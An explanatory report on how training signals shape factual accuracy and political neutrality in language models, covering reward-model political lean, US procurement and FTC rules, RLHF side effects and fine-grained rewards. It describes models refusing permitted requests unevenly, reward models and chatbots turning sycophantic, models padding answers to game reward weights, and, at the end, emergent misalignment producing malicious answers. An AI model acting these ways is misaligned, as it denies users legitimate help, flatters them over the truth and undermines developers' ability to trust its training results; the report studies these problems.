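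Time, hardware and money limit how carefully developers can check responses for accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained on 4,000 questions with four responses each, which required 16,000 checks. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response, so running the checks one after another would take about 22 days. The researchers' faster version takes less than five seconds per response, but it used 32 high-end graphics processors for checking alone. Human checkers, at $4 per response, would have cost $64,000.

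Li and colleagues compared their reward with VeriScore on 50 responses, running as many steps as possible in parallel. VeriScore took 10.9 seconds per response, made 33 web searches and read about 334,000 tokens. Their reward took 2 seconds, made no searches and read about 1,450 tokens. These figures exclude the 20 hours they spent preparing the checklists and the small model, but developers can reuse both. Scoring toxicity with Perspective was free and much faster.

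### Misconceptions, rare facts and current error rates

TruthfulQA is often used as a factuality benchmark, including in Li and Ng's experiments, but it measures only whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, which the model may have read thousands of times. Errors about facts the model has never read, such as a minor politician's birthday, have a different cause. Kalai and colleagues also separate these causes, and note that post-training has reduced errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

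Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on questions about obscure facts, and vice versa. A model could learn to reject every familiar myth and still invent birthdays, or know thousands of obscure dates and still repeat the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Training on TruthfulQA-style questions might also teach a model to reject true beliefs because they are popular.

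Other benchmarks test different skills, and a "hallucination rate" can come from any of them. In HaluEval's question-answering task, a model decides which of two answers is correct, so the task measures whether the model recognises a falsehood, not whether it would write one. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, while LongFact and Biography test long ones. FACTS Grounding tests whether an answer stays faithful to a document.

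The most recent figures for leading models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models abstain. The website Live in the Future lists 2026 hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are best treated as rough, because the website is a secondary source and all three models now have successors.

They also don't mean that GPT-5.5 gets 86% of questions wrong, since the same page gives its accuracy as 57%. The rate covers only questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to these instead of abstaining or answering partially. For GPT-5.5, that means 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions. The website's claim that the model gives about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one comes from dividing 86 by 57, but the correct ratio is about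 0.65. That ratio applies only to questions chosen to be difficult, and ordinary users probably see far fewer errors.

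## Truthfulness and political neutrality as joint requirements

A reward model trained only to distinguish true statements from false ones can also learn to score one side's political statements higher. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found this in 2024, using training data that contained almost no politics. The result matters more now because the US government requires the language models it buys to be both truthful and politically neutral.

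### Training on facts, testing on politics

Earlier research by Santurkar and others found that pretrained models lean right politically and shift left during fine-tuning. Preference data often rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was hard to tell which caused the shift. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues isolated truthfulness by training reward models only on true and false statements.

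The statements came from four datasets:

- TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, among other topics.
- FEVER contains claims about people, places and other subjects, based on Wikipedia.
- SciQ consists of science questions with right and wrong answers.
- The researchers made the fourth dataset themselves, using GPT-4 and Gemini to write 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods. They checked several hundred of these and judged 90% to 95% to be objectively true or false.

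They trained Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to score the true statement in each pair above the false one. They ran each of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes five times, on different splits of the data.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements for measuring the reward models' political lean. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. None of these statements were in the reward models' training data. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size.

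Fulay and colleagues also tested three open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three leaned left as well.

### Where the lean reversed

The lean varied a lot by topic. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a statement's reward from its topic, its political side and the model that scored it. One coefficient gives the general effect of being right-leaning, and another gives how each topic changes that effect. Their sum is the reward gap between right- and left-leaning statements on that topic. Positive numbers in the table mean that right-leaning statements scored higher.

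| Topic | Models trained on true and false statements | Models trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 | −0.669 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 | −0.538 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 | −0.860 |
| Climate change | −0.066 | −1.371 |
| Taxation | +0.031 | +0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 | −0.483 |

Both groups of models preferred right-leaning statements about taxes. Only the models trained on true and false statements did so for the death penalty.

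The table's two columns don't share a unit, so although most numbers in the last column are several times larger, they don't show that ordinary preference data produces a much stronger lean than factual data. One reward model may spread its scores between −10 and 10 and another between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on what its developers trained it on and for how long. A gap of 0.5 points would then be 2.5% of the first model's range but half of the second's.

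Dividing the gap by the spread of the scores makes models easier to compare:

$$d = \frac{\bar r_{\text{left}} - \bar r_{\text{right}}}{s}.$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{left}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{right}}$ are the average rewards for the two sides, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within each side. A model with a gap of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5 has a $d$ of 0.1. A model with a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a $d$ of 0.5, so it has the stronger lean despite its smaller gap.

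Fulay and colleagues reported this standardised gap for the three open reward models, but they ran the regression on the original scores. Models with widely spread scores therefore also have more influence on the results within each column.

The finding that larger models lean further left may have the same weakness. For the models trained on true and false statements, it is based on average rewards, and the gap between those averages could grow because a larger model spreads its scores more widely. Counting how often the left-leaning statement gets the higher reward in its pair would avoid this problem, because multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change which one is higher. The researchers also trained the sizes differently, adjusting every parameter of the smallest model but only a small set of added parameters in the other two.

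### What could explain the lean

The researchers tested two explanations. The simpler was that the factual datasets contained political material. They searched for political keywords, read the matches, and found that about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset was political. SciQ, for instance, had 35 examples about climate change. The researchers had removed this material before training the models described above, so it can't account for the result.

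The other explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" unusually often, a reward model could learn to penalise the word and appear to have a political preference. To check this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the dataset written by GPT-4 and Gemini, it leaned the same way as the Pythia models, so style may well explain that part of the result. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs.

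That leaves at least three possible explanations. One is that the political statements, which a language model wrote, may be flawed. Fulay and colleagues say they asked for pairs with similar style and length, but their published prompt doesn't include that request, and some of the pairs are poorly matched. In the pair on LGBTQ+ rights, the left-leaning statement is a call for equal rights for everyone, while the right-leaning one is a claim that such rights undermine traditional values. A reward model that simply gave agreeable sentences higher scores would favour the left-leaning statement here. The classifier might not detect this difference in tone, because tone doesn't depend only on short sequences of words.

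Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found none that expressed an inappropriate position. However, a small language model gave the right-leaning statements an average probability of only 65% of being conservative, while it gave the left-leaning ones 81% of being liberal. All 12 combinations used the same statements, so a flaw in them could have affected every result, which makes 11 out of 12 weaker evidence than it appears.

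Another possibility is that the lean comes from pretraining. A few thousand true and false statements can't teach a model much about the world, but they can train it to reward features it already learned, such as the style of reliable sources. If left-leaning claims appear in that style more often than right-leaning ones in the pretraining text, the model will give them higher rewards too. This fits the larger lean in larger models, which learn more from pretraining. A good test would be to train the same models on something unrelated to truth, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and check for a similar lean. Fulay and colleagues leave the comparison with other objectives to future research.

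The facts may also sometimes favour one side. Many political statements include a factual claim, and an accurate reward model should give a higher score to the side whose claim has better support, which would not be "bias". But if this explained the gap in scores, the gap should be especially large on climate change, where one side's factual claims have strong scientific support. For the models trained on true and false statements, the gap on climate change was less than a third of the gap on labour unions, though removing the climate questions from the training data may have reduced the climate gap somewhat. Many of the other statements are about what a government should do, which facts alone can't settle.

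The pretraining explanation seems the most plausible of the three, though it's hard to rule out the first without better test statements. Nobody trained a chatbot with these reward models, so we don't know how much of their political lean a user would notice.

### The two principles in US procurement

A developer that sells language models to the US government has to care about both truthfulness and political neutrality. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

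The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

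The White House argues that DEI replaces a commitment to truth with a commitment to preferred outcomes. In one of its examples, an AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in its pictures. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. According to the executive order, the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. Trump was blunter when he signed it, saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

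The Founding Fathers are a good example for the government's case. A demographic target that is reasonable for pictures of fictional nurses will make pictures of George Washington inaccurate, because he was a real person with a particular appearance. This supports the claim that such targets need exceptions, but it doesn't show that attention to race or sex generally makes a model less accurate, since errors can also come from data that underrepresents a group.

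It's unclear how the order applies to an accidental political lean like the one at MIT, where researchers wanted accurate reward models and got left-leaning ones. The ban on encoding partisan judgements covers only intentional ones, and "manipulate" also suggests intent. But the order also states without qualification that models "shall be neutral". A vendor whose model has an accidental lean could therefore argue that it complies, and an agency could plausibly disagree.

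### What a vendor must document

On 11 December 2025, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), issued the detailed instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The memorandum applies to every language model an agency buys, except for national security systems, where Vought only encourages agencies to follow it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must put the principles into new contracts, and into existing ones where practicable. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

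For any language model, an agency must ask the vendor for at least four things:

1. an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model
2. a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the benchmark scores
3. guides or tutorials for users
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the intended use calls for it, for example because the public will use the model. The additional information can include:

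- what the developer did during training that affects factual accuracy
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question
- the kinds of output that safety filters block
- any training that took place outside the United States
- any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests
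- benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions
- any filters, prompts or further training that a reseller has added.

Executive Order 14319 lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgements, for instance through the system prompt or the specifications for the model's behaviour. Under the order, agencies should avoid demanding model weights and similarly sensitive data where possible. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and must then pay for removing the model.

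Most of this is paperwork that large developers already produce. The required minimum doesn't include a test of political lean, and the memorandum sets no passing score for one. Vought also recognises that the principles matter more in some products than in others. A tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents needs to be accurate, but it will rarely deal with partisan topics.

In a memo dated 20 October 2026, the Pentagon told its buyers how to apply the rules. Harper (2026) describes the memo's three templates in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. One helps officials choose which documents to request, another tells vendors what to submit, and the third supplies contract language. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, a contractor has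 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules. The guidance also covers subcontractors.

### The draft contract clause and the industry's objections

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, wants to go further with a standard clause. The first published version of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant to cover all contracts for AI capabilities. *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), a post on the law blog Subject to Inquiry, explains that the draft allowed the government to test a system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without revealing its test methods. A contractor whose system failed to meet the principles could lose the contract.

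GSA revised the clause and asked for comments on it in June. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the new version exempts language models that are inside common commercial products or incidental to a purchase. Contractors would have to ensure that any other model is "developed and monitored" according to the principles, and would have to pass relevant obligations on to subcontractors.

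The clause was still a proposal when comments closed in August 2026. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists the June notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), as a proposed rule, but the notice itself announces listening sessions and requests comments. *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, by the accounting firm BDO, describes the notice as a step before formal rulemaking.

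Companies mostly object that the clause makes them responsible for things they can't control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports on more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold such a platform responsible for every aspect of how a third party's system behaves. It wants GSA to withdraw the rule and disputes the agency's authority to issue it. Nvidia worries that the clause could exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, from federal contracts, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and no way to meet its terms.

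A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, told GSA that contractors who merely operate a model generally can't guarantee its neutrality. This seems right for resellers, who can change the system prompt or add a filter but can't find out which outputs a reward model scored highly during training unless the developer discloses it. M-26-04 accounts for this better than the clause seems to, because it tells agencies to expect less information from vendors further removed from the developer. The objection is weaker when the contractor is also the developer, because a developer can choose the training data and run the tests.

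### Accuracy and anti-discrimination law

The rules described so far apply to what the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, and its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) sets out a theory that would reach products sold to everyone. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July. At the end of August the Register still showed it as a proposal with no effective date. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, so even a final version would probably bind companies only loosely.

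The law already prohibits deceptive business conduct, and in its announcement the FTC (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it distorts a system's outputs to pursue an undisclosed ideological objective. People who pay for an AI system expect objective and accurate answers, partly because companies promise them. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that the proposal cites data suggesting that people accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them. They are therefore unlikely to notice if a company deliberately makes an answer worse.

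The FTC applies the argument to state laws against algorithmic discrimination, especially Colorado's. It contends that Colorado appears to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides conflicting state law. A company could be deceiving its customers even if it steered a model only to comply with a state law. It might avoid this by disclosing the steering, but according to Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it would have to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of what consumers asked for or would expect.

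The FTC's proposed policy statement comes close to regulating the training signal. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to check that their public claims about accuracy match the objectives they optimise a model for, and to record any competing objectives. A developer who rewarded low toxicity, or an even split of men and women in stories, would have such an objective. As Spencer Fane notes, the FTC accepts that systems legitimately balance accuracy with goals such as brevity and relevance, but it is difficult to say which goals consumers expect. Most people probably expect a chatbot not to insult them, and fewer have a view about whether the nurses in its stories are men or women.

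Some of the opposition comes from civil-rights and free-speech groups. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) divides AI outputs into speech and conduct and argues that the FTC is wrong about both.

The ACLU regards a developer's decisions about what a chatbot should and shouldn't write as editorial choices, like those of a newspaper or social media company. The First Amendment protects such choices, and the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the government may not interfere with private speech to balance the marketplace of ideas. Requiring disclosure wouldn't necessarily avoid the constitutional problem, because courts have repeatedly rejected laws that make companies state their views on contested political topics.

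The ACLU argues that deciding who gets a job, a loan or a flat is conduct, which governments can regulate. A law against discrimination in hiring therefore doesn't compel anyone to say something false. The ACLU also disputes that such laws reduce accuracy. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that bias would make the recommendations more accurate about qualifications. Finally, the ACLU thinks consumers may reasonably expect an AI tool to obey the law, including laws against discrimination.

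The LinkedIn case shows that a model's accuracy depends on which outcome it is meant to predict. An algorithm can be good at predicting who will apply for a job but bad at predicting who would do it well. "Accuracy" in the FTC's sense has no single meaning for such a system until someone chooses the outcome, and anti-discrimination law affects that choice. The ACLU's distinction between speech and conduct is less clear for language models, though, because a model that summarises job applications for a recruiter produces text that helps determine who gets an interview.

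Other groups add objections of their own:

- The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the FTC's claim that addressing bias makes a system less accurate, and argues that it contradicts more than a decade of research.
- The Future of Free Speech (2026) warns that the policy would make the government the arbiter of truth for AI-generated speech, and that the FTC leaves "ideological objectives" undefined.
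- TechFreedom complains that the FTC applies its disclosure principle to one set of viewpoints but not another.
- The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations want the FTC to withdraw the statement.

The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC about state laws like Colorado's, which it thinks raise free speech problems of their own by pressing companies to modify their models. But it would rather address concerns about accuracy through education than regulation.

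TechFreedom's objection seems the hardest for the FTC to answer on its own terms. A hidden goal that makes answers less accurate misleads buyers whatever its politics. The case for this principle would be much stronger if the FTC enforced it as readily against a model that secretly favoured conservative positions or its owner's businesses as against one that secretly favoured diversity.

### Which measure could show compliance

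To show truth-seeking, a vendor could report scores on a factuality benchmark, preferably one that gives credit for admitting uncertainty, which the order also requires. For neutrality, the only method M-26-04 names is testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to write one persuasive essay supporting a higher minimum wage and another opposing it, then compare the quality of the arguments, the number of disclaimers and how often the model refuses.

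This works like the matched prompts that Demir and colleagues used for race and gender, and it's closer to what users see than the MIT test, which scores statements someone else wrote. But it has the same weakness, because some pairs shouldn't get equal treatment. A model that argued equally well for and against the claim that humans are warming the climate would look perfectly neutral, but it might have to invent evidence for one of the essays. The truth-seeking principle counts against that, at least if the user wants information rather than a debating exercise.

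The result therefore depends on which disputes the tester treats as factual, and that choice is itself politically contested.

A test could instead measure both properties with factual questions alone. Suppose half of the questions have true answers that support a claim common on the left, and the other half have answers that support a claim common on the right. If $a_L$ and $a_R$ are the shares a model gets right, then

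$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a_L + a_R}{2}, \qquad \text{lean} = a_L - a_R.$$

A model that scores 90% on both halves of the test is accurate and balanced. A model that scores 96% and 84% has the same overall accuracy, but its mistakes tend to favour the left. A model that scores 60% on both is balanced but unreliable. Measuring accuracy and balance together makes it harder to achieve neutrality by treating true and false claims alike. The two halves would need to be equally difficult, and people on both sides would have to accept the answers. The test also doesn't cover questions of value, where most of the disagreement may be.

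Like a demographic association, a political lean usually shows only across many outputs, so a single refusal to write a speech against gun control is weak evidence of one. But agencies must let users report individual outputs, and the Pentagon's 15-day deadline starts with a notice about an output that appears noncompliant. A sensible response to such a notice would be to run the opposite prompt many times, in this case a request for a speech supporting gun control.

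"Many" can be a large number. Suppose a model refuses 15% of requests from one side and 10% from the other. With 100 prompts per side, the difference of five percentage points has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{100} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 points, so it could easily be chance. It takes about 350 prompts per side for the difference to reach two standard errors. The results also need a breakdown by topic. A reward model that favoured the left on labour unions and the right on taxes by the same amount would have an average lean of zero.

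A language model is the cheapest judge of the essays, but the three open reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested all preferred left-leaning statements. A judge with that preference could rate a balanced model as leaning right, or miss a left lean in the model. Having human judges from both parties rate at least a sample of the essays would be a useful check.

Publishing the test lets vendors train on its prompts and score well without becoming more neutral on other prompts. Secret tests of the kind in GSA's early draft would make this harder, but a vendor that failed would have no way to check whether the prompts were fair or the judge was biased. An agency could publish the method and some example pairs, keep the remaining pairs secret for testing, and release them once it has new ones to use.

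The ban on encoding partisan judgements concerns intent, which none of these tests could establish. For that, an agency would have to examine evidence such as the instructions to labellers, the system prompt and the composition of the reward. M-26-04 allows agencies to ask about training and system prompts, but only as part of the additional information. In the MIT experiment, such records would show four sets of true and false statements and no political aim, even though the resulting models leaned left.

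## Experiments that vary the signal or the measure

The MIT researchers trained reward models on true and false statements, and found a political lean only because they tested for one. Other training signals have side effects too, so whether a training run looks successful depends on what researchers measure afterwards as well as what they rewarded.

### One training run, five measures

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues kept the training the same and varied the measure. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, whose labels mix helpfulness, politeness and many other qualities. Each model went through SFT on the preferred responses, then one copy was trained with PPO and another with DPO. They ran five tests at every stage.

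| Test | Main effect of SFT | Result after PPO or DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: highest Perspective score among five continuations | Slight rise | Almost no net change |
| Stereotypes: share of 1,152 statements the model agrees with | Most of the rise | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 |
| Truthfulness: accuracy on 817 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions | Most of the fall | Down 25% on average |
| Ethics: share of 983 wrong actions the model says are not wrong | Some improvement | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
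| Privacy: how often the model reveals details it should keep private | Little change | Up 12% on average |

The averages for truthfulness and privacy are relative changes, so a 25% fall would, for example, lower accuracy from 40% to 30%. A developer who ran only the ethics test would conclude that this training had worked, while one who ran only the toxicity test would conclude that it had no effect.

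Toxicity hardly changed, apparently because the effects of the two stages offset each other. Perspective scored 5.7% of the preferred responses above 0.5 for toxicity, and SFT teaches a model to imitate those along with the rest. The rate was higher among the rejected responses, at 8.6%, so PPO and DPO then pushed the model back towards less toxic text.

The fall in truthfulness may be partly due to a change in answer format. The models had to repeat the correct option from a list, and before training they followed that instruction 92% to 100% of the time. Li and colleagues don't give the figure for the trained models. If those models replied in their own words more often, that would explain some of the lost accuracy.

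### Prejudice, sycophancy or a habit of saying "yes"

Each question in the stereotype test ends with "Between Yes and No, I choose", and the bias score counts the "yes" answers. The ethics test has the same format and asks whether an action is morally wrong. All 983 actions are morally wrong, so "yes" is always the right answer. A model that became more likely to answer "yes" for any reason would look both more prejudiced and more ethical.

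If a model ignores the content and answers "yes" with probability $p$, its bias score is $p$ and its ethics error is $1-p$. A rise in $p$ from about 0.43 to about 0.61 would fit the average ethics results. The bias score ended above 0.8, so a uniform drift toward "yes" can't fully explain the results, but it would move both scores in the directions Li and colleagues observed.

Their explanation is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Training on helpful responses could plausibly encourage this. But the prompt doesn't present the stereotype as the user's opinion, so a preference for the word "yes" would produce the same result.

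The size of the jump is also hard to interpret, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer. If the probability of "yes" rose from 45% to 55% on every statement, the bias score would go from 0 to 1. A small shift is quite possible, since the two largest models had a very low learning rate during SFT, a fiftieth of the smallest model's.

A better test would pair each stereotype with its denial and subtract one rate of agreement from the other:

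$$\text{bias} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{stereotype}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{denial}).$$

A model that says "yes" to everything would score zero. The ethics test similarly needs harmless actions so that a model can't pass by condemning everything.

Some newer models lean towards "no" rather than "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to classify legal texts. In the English tasks, GPT-4o chose the second of two options 1,265 times out of 3,394. When Braun turned the choice into a yes-or-no question, GPT-4o gave the equivalent answer, "no", 2,145 times. The other four models also shifted towards "no". Four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then had the opposite meaning. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Classifying legal texts is very different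 from judging stereotypes, but the experiment shows that the wording of a yes-or-no test alone can change the score a lot.

Researchers can measure sycophancy more directly by first checking what a model knows. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a test that keeps only the multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, even when the options swap places. The sycophancy rate is the share of those questions on which the model changes to a wrong answer after a user states a wrong opinion. This method can separate agreement with a stereotype from sycophancy only if the test also varies who holds the opinion.

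Reward models can teach sycophancy, because many of them also favor answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where they had preferred the correct answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they switched to a user's wrong suggestion between 22% and 55% of the time. The researchers tried to remove the part of each model's internal representation that encodes agreement, with uneven results. In one model, the rate fell from 50% to 36% on MMLU but rose from 76% to 89% on mathematics questions. Sycophantic reward models can't explain most of the rise in bias score that Li and colleagues found, though, because it happened mainly during SFT, which doesn't use a reward model.

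### Tracing a change to its training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to find the conversations responsible for each change. They used an influence function, which estimates how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if training gave more weight to a training example $z$:

$$I(z, z') = -\,\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, $I$ is usually negative, so extra weight on $z$ would lower the loss on $z'$. Computing $H$ is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, so the researchers used an approximation.

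The researchers compared the model's answers before and after each training step. They then reversed the sign of each example's influence and rescaled it to a contribution score between −1 and 1. A high score means an example pushed the model in the direction it actually moved. When they picked out conversations that looked harmful to a human reader, the scores mostly matched their intuition.

This gives developers a list of examples to inspect or delete. Li and colleagues suggest deleting the worst ones but don't report retraining a model without them, so we don't know how much of the damage deleting them would undo. For PPO, the scores measure influence on the reward model rather than on the language model.

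Average scores can hide large effects that cancel out. For truthfulness in the largest Pythia model, the average contribution during SFT was only 0.021. Li and colleagues interpret a low average as a sign that a few examples caused most of the change, and a plot of the individual scores supports this here. One example at 1.00 and 999 at 0.02 would give about that average, but so would a dataset in which half the examples scored 0.50 and half −0.46.

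Attribution also doesn't solve the problem with the bias score. It can identify conversations that made "yes" more likely, but the "yes" could still reflect prejudice, sycophancy or a preference for the word.

### One method with toxicity and factual-error rewards

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) changed the signal but kept the method largely the same in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Instead of one reward at the end of a response, as in ordinary RLHF, they gave PPO a reward after each part of the response. Their version can also add up rewards from several models. They used it to reduce toxicity in one experiment and factual errors in another.

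| | Toxicity | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | GPT-2 large | T5-large |
| Task | Continuing sentences from the web | Answering questions from supplied passages |
| Source of the labels | Perspective, which learned from millions of other people's ratings | Crowdworkers, who marked the errors in about 2,800 answers |
| Cost of the labels | Free | About six minutes and $1.65 per answer |
| Text scored at a time | One sentence | One sentence |
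| Other rewards | None | Relevance and completeness |

The factual labels took about 280 hours and cost about $4,600. Such labels cost less than writing good answers, which takes about 15 minutes each, and no more than asking the same workers which of several answers they prefer. The workers also agreed more often about specific errors than about overall preference. But the resulting reward model classified only 78% of sentences correctly, even when given the relevant passages.

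For toxicity, Wu and colleagues rewarded each sentence according to how much it changed the Perspective score $t$ of the text so far:

$$r_j = t(y_1 \dots y_{j-1}) - t(y_1 \dots y_j), \qquad \sum_j r_j = t(\varnothing) - t(y).$$

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so apart from a constant, the sentence-level rewards add up to the same total as a single reward of $1-t(y)$, where $t(y)$ is the toxicity of the full text. Scoring each sentence only lets the algorithm identify earlier, and more precisely, where the toxicity came from.

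The average maximum toxicity of four continuations fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with a single reward and to 0.081 with one reward per sentence. The single reward also made the text less fluent, raising its perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model from 9.6 to 11.8, while the sentence-level reward raised it only to 9.8. But the evaluation was circular, because Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity score.

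Wu and colleagues didn't check the detoxified model for factual errors or the question-answering model for toxicity, and the two experiments used different models and tasks. The experiments therefore show that the method can use either signal, but not how training on one affects performance on the other.

### When several rewards compete

The question-answering experiment shows much more about combining rewards. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the total reward for an answer is

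$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(x, y, j),$$

where $k$ runs over relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, $w_k$ is the weight on each, and $j$ counts the segments that each reward model scores. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each clause, and the factual model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model gives one number to the whole answer.

Wu and colleagues kept the weights on facts and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on relevance.

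| Weight on relevance | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged accurate | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

The share of accurate sentences changed by ten percentage points although the weight on facts stayed the same. The relevance weight may explain this. Suppose the model copies a true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses from a passage. It receives 0.5 for accuracy and loses the relevance weight once for each clause. The net reward is -0.3 at a weight of 0.4, -0.1 at 0.3, and +0.1 at 0.2. Padding an answer with copied sentences therefore raises the reward only at the lowest weight, and it would also raise the share of accurate sentences, since copied sentences are usually accurate. The longest answers did draw heavily on the passages.

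A reward's weight alone doesn't measure its importance, because a reward that scores every clause has more chances to affect the total than one that scores the whole answer.

Leaving out a reward altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, the average answer length grew from 102 to 179, and the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual reward, which left only relevance and completeness, the share of accurate sentences fell to 64.0%, below both the 82.5% with all three rewards and the 73.5% before reinforcement learning. The model answered questions directly, ignored the passages and made things up.

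Most of these figures come from the reward models used in training. As a check, human judges rated answers to 200 test questions and found fewer factual errors in the new model's answers than in those of a model trained on ordinary preferences. The improvement in overall quality was modest. The judges preferred the new model's answers 30.5% of the time and the other model's 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

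Wu and colleagues suggest adding toxicity detection to the same framework. With a weighted sum, a model could make up for rudeness with accuracy. If a true sentence adds 0.5 to the reward and an insult subtracts 0.3, the model gains by including both. A developer could raise the penalty for toxicity, but this would also increase the penalty for harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, including text flagged because of its dialect. The developer could instead give no reward to responses above a toxicity limit. This would prevent the trade, but the result would depend heavily on where the limit is.

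### What happens when a model learns to be wrong

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reversed the factual signal by training models to give incorrect answers. Betley and others had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

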